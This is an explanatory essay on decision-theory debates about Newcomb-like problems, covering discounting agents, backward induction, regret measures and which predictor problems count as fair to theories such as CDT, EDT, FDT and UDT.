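A learner that stores one value for each act can drift to two-boxing because it doesn't track how its choices affect later forecasts. In the comments on Finnveden's post, Demski asked Kosoy about an agent that does know how the predictor works, and knows that one-boxing today would fill the box next time, but takes both boxes anyway because next time is so far off.

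### An agent that won't wait

Demski's predictor learns from past choices, and its encounters with the agent are very far apart. Demski gave no figures, so suppose the predictor copies the agent's last choice, the agent values a dollar a year from now at 95 cents, and they meet every 148 years. The discount factor γ between encounters is then about 0.0005, which is below the threshold of k/M = 0.001. A million dollars at the next encounter is worth about $500 today, so the agent takes the $1,000 at this encounter and at every later one.

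Demski thought something had gone wrong. The agent prefers two-boxing each time it meets the predictor, yet it would prefer to have been an agent that predictably one-boxes. It would also bind itself to one-boxing next time if it could.

Kosoy replied that the agent should two-box, because it "prefers sacrificing the future for short term gain". If the box starts out empty, always two-boxing is worth $1,000.50 to this agent and always one-boxing is worth $500.25. Each time the agent one-boxes, it gives up k and gets back γM, which is half as much, so always two-boxing also beats any mix of the two.

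Wishing to have been a one-boxer doesn't show that she is mistaken. An agent that finds the box empty would be a million dollars richer if it had one-boxed 148 years ago, and it no longer cares about the $1,000 it would have given up. Anyone who values the present above the future can have such wishes. People may wish that their great-grandfathers had saved more for them and still save no more for their own descendants.

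Kosoy agreed that the agent would bind itself if the predictor could see the commitment. In today's money, giving up the visible $1,000 at the next encounter costs $0.50, and a full box then is worth $500. The agent can still take both boxes today, so it gets the short-term gain and a full box next time.

### The comparison with hyperbolic discounting

Demski answered that the agent's discounting would then be "wrong" in the way that hyperbolic discounting is wrong. An agent with a constant discount factor discounts exponentially, so each further year of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, that proportion shrinks as the delay grows.

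Suppose a hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t years away the weight 1/(1 + t). Offered $100 now or $150 in a year, it takes the $100, because the $150 is worth only $75 to it. If the same rewards are ten and eleven years away, they are worth $9.09 and $12.50, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. Ten years later it will switch to the $100, although it has learned nothing new. An exponential discounter with a yearly factor of 0.6 also takes the $100 now, since it values the $150 at $90. But it still prefers the $100 when the rewards are ten and eleven years away, because the added delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

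The table applies this to the predictor that copies the last choice. The hyperbolic agent weights a reward n encounters away by 1/(1 + 1999n), so both agents value a reward at the next encounter at 0.0005 times the same reward now. All amounts are in today's money.

| When the agent one-boxes | Cost | Later gain, exponential agent | Later gain, hyperbolic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At this encounter | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
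| At the next encounter | $0.50 | $0.25 | $250 |

The hyperbolic agent takes both boxes today and plans to one-box next time, but when next time comes it takes both again. That looks like a mistake, or at least a conflict between its present and later selves. The exponential agent has no such conflict, because it wants to take both boxes today and wants its later self to do the same. It would bind that later self only if the predictor could see the commitment before filling the next box, which raises the gain from $0.25 to $500.

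An exponential agent that made a visible plan to one-box, with nothing to hold it to the plan, would abandon it at the boxes because the plan can affect what goes into the box only before the forecast. A follower of CDT who doesn't discount at all would do the same in a single encounter, so discounting isn't the cause. Some defenders of two-boxing build on this difference in time. According to Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, Sorensen (1983) and Burgess (2004) separate the agent's conclusion about what is in the opaque box from a later opportunity to revise the decision and take the other box too.

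Demski was unsure about the comparison. It would turn the dispute into a question about the right way to discount, a view he found "somewhat plausible but not obviously right". He wanted Kosoy to consider that something unrelated to discounting was going wrong, and his next two examples are better suited to showing this.

### The last encounter

Suppose the agent reasonably expects this to be its last Newcomb-like problem. However patient it is, its choice can't affect what a later box contains, so it takes both boxes. Demski pointed out that even a predictor with little computing power can predict this choice. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent does worse than a predictable one-boxer.

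If the agent knows in advance which encounter will be the last, the loss spreads from that encounter back to the earlier ones. For example, suppose an agent that doesn't discount (γ = 1) faces ten encounters. In the first, the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to one-box. In later encounters, the agent must also have one-boxed in the previous one.

1. At the tenth encounter nothing follows, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, whatever the agent did at the ninth.
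2. One-boxing at the ninth encounter therefore can't earn a full box at the tenth. The agent takes both boxes, and the predictor foresees this too.
3. The same reasoning applies to the eighth encounter, and so on back to the first.

The agent collects $10,000 in all, while a program that plainly one-boxed every time would collect $10 million. Since the agent is perfectly patient, its preferences about time can't explain the loss.

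The unravelling requires the agent to be nearly certain which encounter is the last. If it expects another with probability h, keeping a good record is worth hγM, so h works like a second discount factor. A patient agent would give up $1,000 for a 1-in-500 chance of meeting the predictor again, because that chance of a million dollars is worth $2,000.

Philosophers have also questioned reasoning backwards from the last round. *Backward-Induction Arguments*, a paper on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, describes critics' objection that ideally rational players who had somehow been cooperating would not necessarily expect defection to follow. The paper restores the argument by assuming that the players would keep their rationality and knowledge even in situations they never reach. It also stresses that the argument has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

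The objection applies to some predictors more than others. Nine rounds of one-boxing give a predictor that learns from the record good reason to predict a tenth, but they give no reason to change a forecast derived from the agent's program.

### A predictor that is right the first time

Demski also gives the agent and the predictor each other's source code and lets them think for a while before their first encounter. The agent still has far more computing power, but the predictor is now likely to be right about even the first choice.

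If the predictor is always right, patience makes no difference, because the reward for one-boxing comes in the same round. Even an agent with γ = 0 gets $999,000 more if it one-boxes. Demski concluded that two-boxing here doesn't express what the steep discounter prefers.

The first forecast needs very little skill to have this effect. Let p₀ be its accuracy with one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and suppose that the predictor copies the agent's last choice from then on. Constant one-boxing has the higher expected total if

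(2p₀ − 1)M > (k − γM)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.0005, this means p₀ must be above about 0.50025. A fixed or random first guess is equivalent to p₀ = 1/2, so the impatient agent should two-box. Demski agreed with Kosoy about that case and said it fit his original description of the problem. Their agreement therefore covers only first guesses that have almost no relation to what the agent will do.

If the first forecast is accurate, the discount factor no longer matters, but the original dispute about a single encounter returns. The calculation compares agents that follow different policies from the start. A causalist already facing the boxes can accept all of its figures and still point out that taking the visible $1,000 won't empty the other box.

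### How the agent could know

Kosoy objected that a much more powerful agent could defy the forecast. She also objected that the agent must have learned of the predictor's accuracy somehow. If it learned this by meeting many similar predictors, it will also have learned to one-box, so she and Demski would recommend the same act.

This answer assumes that the agent's experience included both acts and that the predictors foresaw each of them. Leslie describes a player with this kind of evidence, who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, a note in the opaque box showed that the predictor had foreseen his choice. If the predictor's error rate were as high as 0.015%, a run that long without a mistake would happen only about 5% of the time. But a player who meets the predictor every 148 years would need almost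 three million years to collect this evidence.

Kosoy studies patient agents because a steep discounter that starts out ignorant has no time to learn. At γ = 0.0005, the first round carries 99.95% of the total weight, and even a million dollars at every later encounter is worth only about $500 today. If the predictor responds only to past choices, trying one-boxing once costs $1,000, so nothing the agent could discover would repay it.

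An agent that discounts this steeply between encounters can still know the predictor's rule from other sources. The agent in the example discounts by only 5% a year, so it may be experienced and fairly patient but rarely meet this predictor. In the 148 years between encounters, it can watch other players or study the predictor's program. Kosoy's point applies fully only to an agent that discounts steeply over the time it needs to learn anything at all.

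Demski answers that reasoning can replace experience, as it does for his predictor, a logical inductor. In *Logical Time*, he notes that agents based on logical inductors can predict each other well by examining what similar agents do in similar situations. An agent with the predictor's source code could likewise check how well the predictor forecasts in smaller problems before first facing it.

But accurate prediction doesn't by itself produce cooperation. According to the same post, such agents end up playing roughly correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' moves may depend on each other, but no player can gain by deviating from their assigned move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect, and two players who reach it can predict each other perfectly. To earn the million, Demski's agent also has to settle on one-boxing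 early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.

### Regret over acts and over policies

Demski argued that a two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it. He thought that if researchers defined this kind of regret properly, a learner that tried to minimise it could one-box.

Regret over acts is how much more the other choice would have paid in each round, given what was already in the boxes. Regret over policies is how much more the best policy would have earned over the whole game, with the forecasts changing in response to it. The table gives both for constant one-boxing and constant two-boxing. In the last column, the predictor forecasts a repeat of the player's previous choice, and the opaque box starts out empty.

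| | Regret over acts | Regret over policies, predictor right from the start | Regret over policies, last-choice predictor, γ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000 a round | $0 | $500.25 in total |
| Always two-box | $0 | $999,000 a round | $0 |

The impatient two-boxer in Demski's first example has no regret by either measure, which supports Kosoy's view that it simply prefers the present. The measures conflict when the first forecast is accurate, and that conflict is just as large for a patient agent.

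Kosoy's learning theory compares an agent with the best policy, so she does not defend regret over acts. She and Demski disagree about whether the forecast should change along with the policy. For a predictor that reads only source code, Kosoy treats the forecast as fixed, so she expects a learner to two-box. Demski compares the learner with an agent running a different program, for which the predictor would have made a different forecast.

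Schwarz describes a similar split among philosophers in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When both boxes are transparent, he considers it rational to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with $1,000. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares would call one-boxing rational because they would judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

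Both standards have awkward consequences. If we judge acts, an agent that finds an empty box in every round for the rest of its life has done nothing wrong. If we judge policies, an agent should leave $1,000 behind because of how a predictor would have responded to a program the agent isn't running. The agent can't observe that response, so Kosoy's question about how it would learn such a thing applies here too.

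Demski wanted to settle on a good notion of regret first, then judge methods of commitment by whether they help an agent achieve it. In another discussion that year, he said he was less certain than Kosoy about which notion was relevant, and she replied that she was still refining hers too. The later post *Infra-Bayesian haggling* argues informally that a type of robust reinforcement learner would, under some assumptions, reach a particular kind of equilibrium in repeated games. It expresses the hope of extending such a result to single games between programs that can read each other's source code, along the lines of Demski's logical time, but does not yet offer a rigorous conjecture.

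## Are problems with logical predictors fair?

Kosoy and Demski also disagree about which failures should count against a decision theory. In the comments on Finnveden's post, Kosoy wrote that she was never convinced that agent simulates predictor is a fair problem when the predictor works by logic. If it is unfair, the fast agent that leaves with $1,000 was unlucky, and its decision theory may not be at fault.

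Defenders of any decision theory have to call some problems unfair, because anyone can invent a problem that the theory will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that always picks the alphabetically first option. The rule does badly in most situations, but its followers would get rich if a reliable mind reader rewarded them and no one else. A mind reader could also give a million dollars only to followers of EDT, or only to people she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem. No theory can earn at least as much as every rival in all of these cases. Anyone who claims that a theory is the best therefore has to say on which problems, and those problems are usually called "fair".

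### Do one-boxers just have better options?

The dispute began with the ordinary Newcomb's problem. One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Lewis used this question as the title of a 1981 article, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Lewis and the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) held, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, and a two-boxer's small winnings don't show that she reasoned badly.

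*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) explains the philosopher James Joyce's (1999) argument that followers of EDT and CDT don't have the same options when they reach the boxes. If the predictor is perfect, the one-boxer faces a full box and can leave with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, while the two-boxer faces an empty box and can leave with nothing or $1,000. The one-boxer ends up $999,000 richer even though she takes the worse of her two options and the two-boxer takes the better of hers. Similarly, an heiress who throws away $1,000 is still richer than a poor woman who picks it up.

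Whether the problem is fair depends on when we compare the players' options. When they reach the boxes, their options are unequal, because the opaque box is full for some and empty for others. But before the forecast, every player faced the same predictor and the same rule, and any of them would have found the opaque box full if she had been going to take only that box. Both sides accept these facts, so they can't settle which comparison is fair by appealing to the facts alone.

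Yudkowsky and Soares object that the charge of rewarding irrationality begs the question, because the two sides are arguing about whether one-boxing is irrational. The charge can still explain why a theory we already know to be bad, such as the alphabetical rule, does well in an isolated case.

But payoffs can't settle the argument alone either. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a demon who tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum, and a person who receives a reward every time she honestly believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. People would do better by being irrational in both cases, but nobody thinks this makes irrationality rational. A one-boxer can agree, because the demon and the rewarder respond to how people think, but she then has to show that Newcomb's predictor does not.

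A CDT agent also can't blame every loss on unequal options. Yudkowsky and Soares return to Death in Damascus, in a version where Death perfectly predicts which city the agent will choose. They offer her a truly random coin for $1, and Death can't predict how it will land. She values survival at $1,000,000, and letting the coin decide would give her a 50% chance of it. Following CDT, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she thinks she already has at least a 50% chance without the coin. She declines it and dies for certain. Anyone else in her place would get the same offer, so she can't complain that others had better options.

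### Payoffs that depend only on the decision

In his 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky had already drawn the distinction that one-boxers need. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who takes only the opaque box, whatever algorithm led them to do so. Yudkowsky contrasts it with imaginary beings that reward people for having a certain gene, or only if they reached their choice by the alphabetical rule.

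In the later paper, Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into an informal definition, calling a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. This excludes problems in which a predictor scans someone's brain and punishes her for following CDT, or in which it punishes her now for what she would do in some other problem. They say that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT on fair problems, and that they have failed to construct an intuitively fair problem where it does worse than a rival theory.

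*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* calls such problems action-determined, meaning that all agents who select the same action get the same result. The payoff is then a function f of the act alone. For a perfect predictor,

f(one-boxing) = M and f(two-boxing) = k.

A predictor with low accuracy can still meet this condition. If it is right about everyone with probability p, the expected payoff is pM for one-boxing and (1 − p)M + k for two-boxing, so it depends only on the act. The predictor's accuracy may differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, but it must not differ between two one-boxers because they reached their decisions in different ways.

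Several other predictors count as fair only if we stretch the definition. The predictor that looks at dates of birth gives a thirty-year-old one-boxer a million dollars and a fifty-year-old one-boxer nothing. This violates the fairness condition, although it gives no decision theory an advantage. A predictor that knows the agent's probability of one-boxing leaves less, on average, for an agent who took one box because of a coin toss than for one who was certain to take it. That predictor is fair only if we count the agent's whole policy as the decision. A predictor that reads past choices makes today's payoff depend on earlier behaviour, so it is fair only if the whole series counts as one problem.

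### Where a slow predictor breaks the rule

In 2018 Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether the "agent simulates predictor" problem is fair in this sense. He was inclined to accept the FDT paper's defence of Newcomb's problem, but he thought it did not apply here. A slow predictor can forecast an agent only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. If the algorithm is more complex, the predictor may make a mistake, so the outcome depends on the agent's algorithm as well as its choice.

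Suppose the predictor with a laptop and one minute fills the box only if it can establish that the agent will one-box. A program whose first line tells it to take one box and stop gets $1,000,000. Another program also takes one box, but only after spending an hour weighing every argument in the literature. The predictor may be unable to establish in one minute what this program will do, in which case the program gets nothing. The two programs then get different results for the same act because of how they arrived at it.

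Whether a problem is action-determined depends on what would happen to every agent, including those the predictor can't follow. So Drescher's problem may not be action-determined even if its predictor makes no mistake about the fast agent. The original story doesn't say what the predictor does when it reaches no conclusion. In the proof-based version it leaves the box empty, so a one-boxer whose reasoning is too long to follow doesn't get the million dollars.

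The predictor has much the same effect as a rule that pays only programs that finish within a minute, although it isn't meant to penalize long calculations. Few people would call that rule a fair test of how to decide.

Leong was careful to say that an unfair problem may still deserve attention, since life is often unfair. By "fair" he roughly meant a problem from a class on which an agent should always be able to get the best possible result. Slepnev, who had published Drescher's problem seven years earlier, replied that he had defined three such classes for UDT and that they were basically equivalent:

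- games for one player, drawn as a tree of possible situations and choices;
- programs that can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program will ever stop;
- formulas in provability logic, which describe what a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove.

None of the three accounts for computation time. The game tree doesn't represent it, the oracle answers immediately, and provability logic covers whether a proof exists but not how long it is. The agent simulates predictor problem depends on one side running out of time, so it can't be stated in these terms. Slepnev said that it didn't fit any of his classes and didn't seem fair "in spirit" either. He had not managed to define a class of fair problems for ordinary programs, which can run out of time, and he called this an open question.

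### The program that always defects

Kosoy objected to the idea of a weak predictor more directly. In the Finnveden thread she recalled a joke about a "predictor" for the Prisoner's Dilemma whose code is a single instruction to defect, with a comment that it defects only because it knows the other player will defect. She called the joke half-serious, because she thought the idea of a weak predictor becomes absurd when taken to the limit, and perhaps even before that.

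In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent program would be a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing and never fills the opaque box. It is always right about a player who always two-boxes.

This problem is action-determined, because one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 no matter who chooses or why. It is therefore a fair problem, and the right choice is to take both boxes. Kosoy's example shows that a program can have a perfect record with some agents without predicting anything, and that an agent that one-boxes for everything called a predictor will sometimes get $0 instead of $1,000.

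Unlike Kosoy's program, the laptop can change its forecast in response to an agent that settles on one-boxing early enough. Kosoy's program is the limiting case, a predictor that follows none of the agent's reasoning. Its forecast stays the same however early the agent decides, so two-boxing is always better by k.

Demski conceded that some predictors must be so weak that an agent shouldn't care about them. He was also willing to stop requiring a theory to solve the purely logical cases, as long as it solved the versions in which the predictor learns. But he found it notable that researchers can build such similar problems from logic and from learning.

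Vladimir Nesov leaned towards Kosoy's view but saw a clue in her joke. He argued that a predictor that started scheming against agents who tried to manipulate it would no longer be a predictor, just another agent with its own goal. Perhaps the predictor can only give up when an agent outthinks it, and giving up works like a commitment because the agent can't persuade the predictor to fill the box.

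### Fairness in the long run

The LessWrong user jessicata gave Leong the opposite answer. She asked him to imagine a long sequence of these problems with growing computing power, like the one Demski considers. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it will eventually learn any steady policy, whatever the agent's source code, and then only the policy affects the payoff.

This helps the program that thinks for an hour before it takes one box. The predictor can't follow the hour of thought in the current problem, but it has time to calculate that the same program one-boxed in much earlier ones. Take a much cruder predictor than a logical inductor, one that has seen n cases of one-boxing and no two-boxing, and gives the next case of one-boxing the probability

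(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If the predictor fills the box whenever its confidence that the slow thinker will one-box is at least 0.95, it starts to do so after 18 cases. By then the slow thinker has earned $18 million less than the program that one-boxes in its first line, and after that the two earn the same. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the slow thinker loses about $6.5 million over the first 1,000 cases, or 0.65% of what was available.

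So the unfairness that Leong found fades over a long series of encounters but remains in a single one. An agent based on a logical inductor still learns to two-box in such a series, but according to jessicata, the problem is then fair, so the failure counts against the agent.

### Is it worth excluding anything?

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, doubted that defining a fair class was useful here at all. For him a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. Newcomb's problem distils something about cooperation from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai believed that Drescher's problem distils something about bargaining, from the game in which a human writes 9 and a UDT agent that can simulate him writes 1. (Soares and Fallenstein credit that game to Slepnev, but Dai said that, as far as he knew, he had thought of it first.)

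In another reply, Gordon Seidoh Worley said that only physically impossible predictors, such as one that never makes a mistake, are unfair. By that standard, the laptop is a fairer predictor than the perfect one in the standard story.

Dai's main argument was that the agent-simulates-predictor problem doesn't look impossible to solve. If a theory can handle it without doing worse elsewhere, Dai saw no reason to exclude it, and thought calling it unfair would just be a way to justify not solving it. Leong suspected that doing well on such problems means doing badly on others. Dai replied that if one theory does well on problems like this and another does well on the rest, a third can first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory suited to it.

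The construction works only if the agent can sort problems while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and Demski's work on policy selection suggests that an agent's earliest beliefs may not be good enough for that. Dai could reply that this is a difficulty to work on. It gives no reason to think that every solution must have a drawback elsewhere, but it does leave Leong's suspicion unrefuted.

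Leong also defended the search for fair classes as theoretical work, arguing that one such class had led to CDT and another to timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. An agent in the world still has to deal with unfair problems, but he thought researchers could learn from both projects.

Part of the disagreement is about what "fair" means. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a problem's fairness by its payoffs, while Kosoy asks whether any sophisticated agent should be able to solve it. These criteria give different results for counterfactual mugging, because its payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, but Kosoy doesn't require every agent to solve it. She added that an agent that expected such problems might want to build a descendant that could precommit.

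### The evil problem

Leong's example suggests that the action-determined condition excludes too much. An older family of problems, which the LessWrong user drnickbone presented in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), suggests that it also lets in too much.

In the first problem, the predictor announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put a million dollars in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed and nothing if it two-boxed. A TDT agent reasons that the simulation will choose as it does, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, so they take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the visible box held just under a million, they would earn nearly twice as much as the TDT agent. Yet the predictor never checks who is choosing, and it pays the same amount to all agents who make the same choice.

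Choosing at random doesn't protect the TDT agent. In the second problem there are ten boxes, and the predictor puts the million in the one that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, with ties going to the lowest-numbered box. The TDT agent's best strategy is to pick each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the million. Any other agent can work this out and take the first box.

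Diffractor's *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* uses a simpler version that can target any decision theory. The agent must take exactly one of two boxes. The predictor works out which one the targeted theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent values its looks at $10. An agent that uses the targeted theory knows that whichever box it takes will contain no money, so it takes the shiny one. An agent that follows another theory can work this out, take the plain box and get $1,000.

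The shiny box pays $10 and the plain one pays $1,000, whoever chooses. The problem is action-determined, but it still seems rigged.

An agent that learns which box would have paid more does even worse. It takes the shiny box for a while, notices that the money was always in the plain one and switches, and then the money moves. The box it didn't take really would have paid more every time, but knowing this doesn't help the agent. With these prizes, it ends up taking the shiny box about 50.5% of the time and averages $5.05 a round, whereas always taking either box would have averaged $505. (Diffractor's own figures are slightly different.)

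Skalse's problem shows that the causalist's appeal to options doesn't help here. The agent may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if a theory called XDT permits taking it, and holds $2,000 otherwise.

1. If XDT recommends the opaque box, that box is empty, and an agent that takes the transparent one does better by $1,000.
2. If XDT recommends the transparent box, the opaque one holds $2,000, and an agent that takes the opaque one does better by $1,000.
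3. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, and an agent that always takes the transparent one does at least as well as any follower of XDT and better than some.

Whoever sets up the boxes only has to work out what XDT recommends, not predict the agent, so every agent finds the same boxes with the same contents. A follower of XDT therefore can't say, as Joyce's two-boxer could of the one-boxer, that any other agent had better options.

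Skalse considers two responses. One is that followers of different theories don't really face the same problem. Their boxes are identical and they see the same things, but if they know which theory they follow, they expect different things to happen when they choose. However, the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT and a follower of CDT who can each foresee their own choice will also have different beliefs about the opaque box, so we could no longer compare their winnings.

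The other answer is that XDT decides correctly when it recommends the transparent box, even though other agents earn more. If it recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing. But an agent that follows another theory and takes the $2,000 surely isn't wrong either, so the rational choice would have to depend on which theory the agent holds. Skalse doubts that this differs much from the first answer.

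### The best an agent can do

Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* considered whether the problems are unfair because the agents know different things. Every agent except the TDT agent can be sure it is not the simulation. One commenter described a variant that removes this advantage, in which the predictor tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. It fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes.

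The CDT agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes one, so the opaque box is full half the time for each. The CDT agent averages $501,000 and the TDT agent $500,000. The TDT agent would do worse by taking both boxes, because the simulated TDT agent would then do the same, and both agents would get $1,000 every time.

Another commenter replied that this does not make the CDT agent any wiser. If it one-boxed, the box would be full on heads too, and it would get $1,000,000 every time. It comes out $1,000 ahead only because its mistake costs the TDT agent more than it costs the CDT agent itself. The verdict therefore depends heavily on whether an agent's earnings are compared with its rival's or with the most it could have earned. The CDT agent earns more than the TDT agent but only about half of what it could, while the TDT agent earns as much as it can.

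Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same difficulty in a footnote. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would. The FDT agent always loses, but a CDT agent might win. They think we should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent in a game that punishes acting like that CDT agent. But they don't know a principled way to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

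### Regret-free problems

Diffractor tried to draw the line by asking whether an agent would be better off deluded. Let E be an environment, and let a(E) be the sequence of acts chosen by an agent that correctly believes it is in E and optimises for it. Write E[a] for the average reward that acts a bring in E. Roughly, E is regret-free if

E[a(E)] ≥ E[a(F)] for every other environment F.

In words, an agent in E would gain nothing by optimising for the wrong environment.

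The evil problem fails this test when its predictor targets the optimising agent. That agent averages $5.05. If it wrongly believed that the plain box always paid, it would take that box every time and average $505, because the false belief would break the link between its acts and the predictor's targeting.

A modified version in which the predictor targets whoever is choosing does pass the test. In this version, nobody gets the $1,000. Followers of every theory get $10 if they take the shiny box and nothing if they take the plain one, and no delusion would get them more than $10. This is the translation that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, at least for this one problem.

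Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor also passes. An agent that optimises for this problem one-boxes and gets M, and no false belief would get the agent more. A version in which the predictor slowly learns the agent's habits should pass for the same reason.

The test is flawed because it ensures fairness only for the optimising agent. A predictor could put the $1,000 wherever a follower of some other theory would not look. The optimising agent takes the money and has no regrets, so the problem counts as fair, although followers of the other theory lose every time. Diffractor suggested judging each problem relative to the agent that faces it, but saw that intuitively fair games could then count as unfair to simple agents. A follower of CDT would be richer if she falsely believed that taking one box put money in it. By the relative standard, ordinary Newcomb is therefore unfair to her,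 which is very close to what Gibbard and Harper originally said.

The table applies these conditions to four predictors. The slow predictor reads source code and leaves the box empty if it can't follow the agent. The evil predictor targets one theory.

| Condition for fairness | Perfect predictor | Slow predictor | Evil predictor | Program that always leaves the box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents have the same options at the boxes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
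| Agents have the same information about the contents | Only if they can't foresee their own choices | Not if only some can work out the forecast | Not if they know which theory they follow | Yes |
| Only the act matters (action-determined) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the policy matters, over a long series | Yes | Yes, if it learns from earlier cases | Yes | Yes |
| The problem fits a model in which thinking takes no time | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
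| Regret-free | Yes | Yes, if it learns the agent's habits | Not if it targets the optimising agent | Yes |
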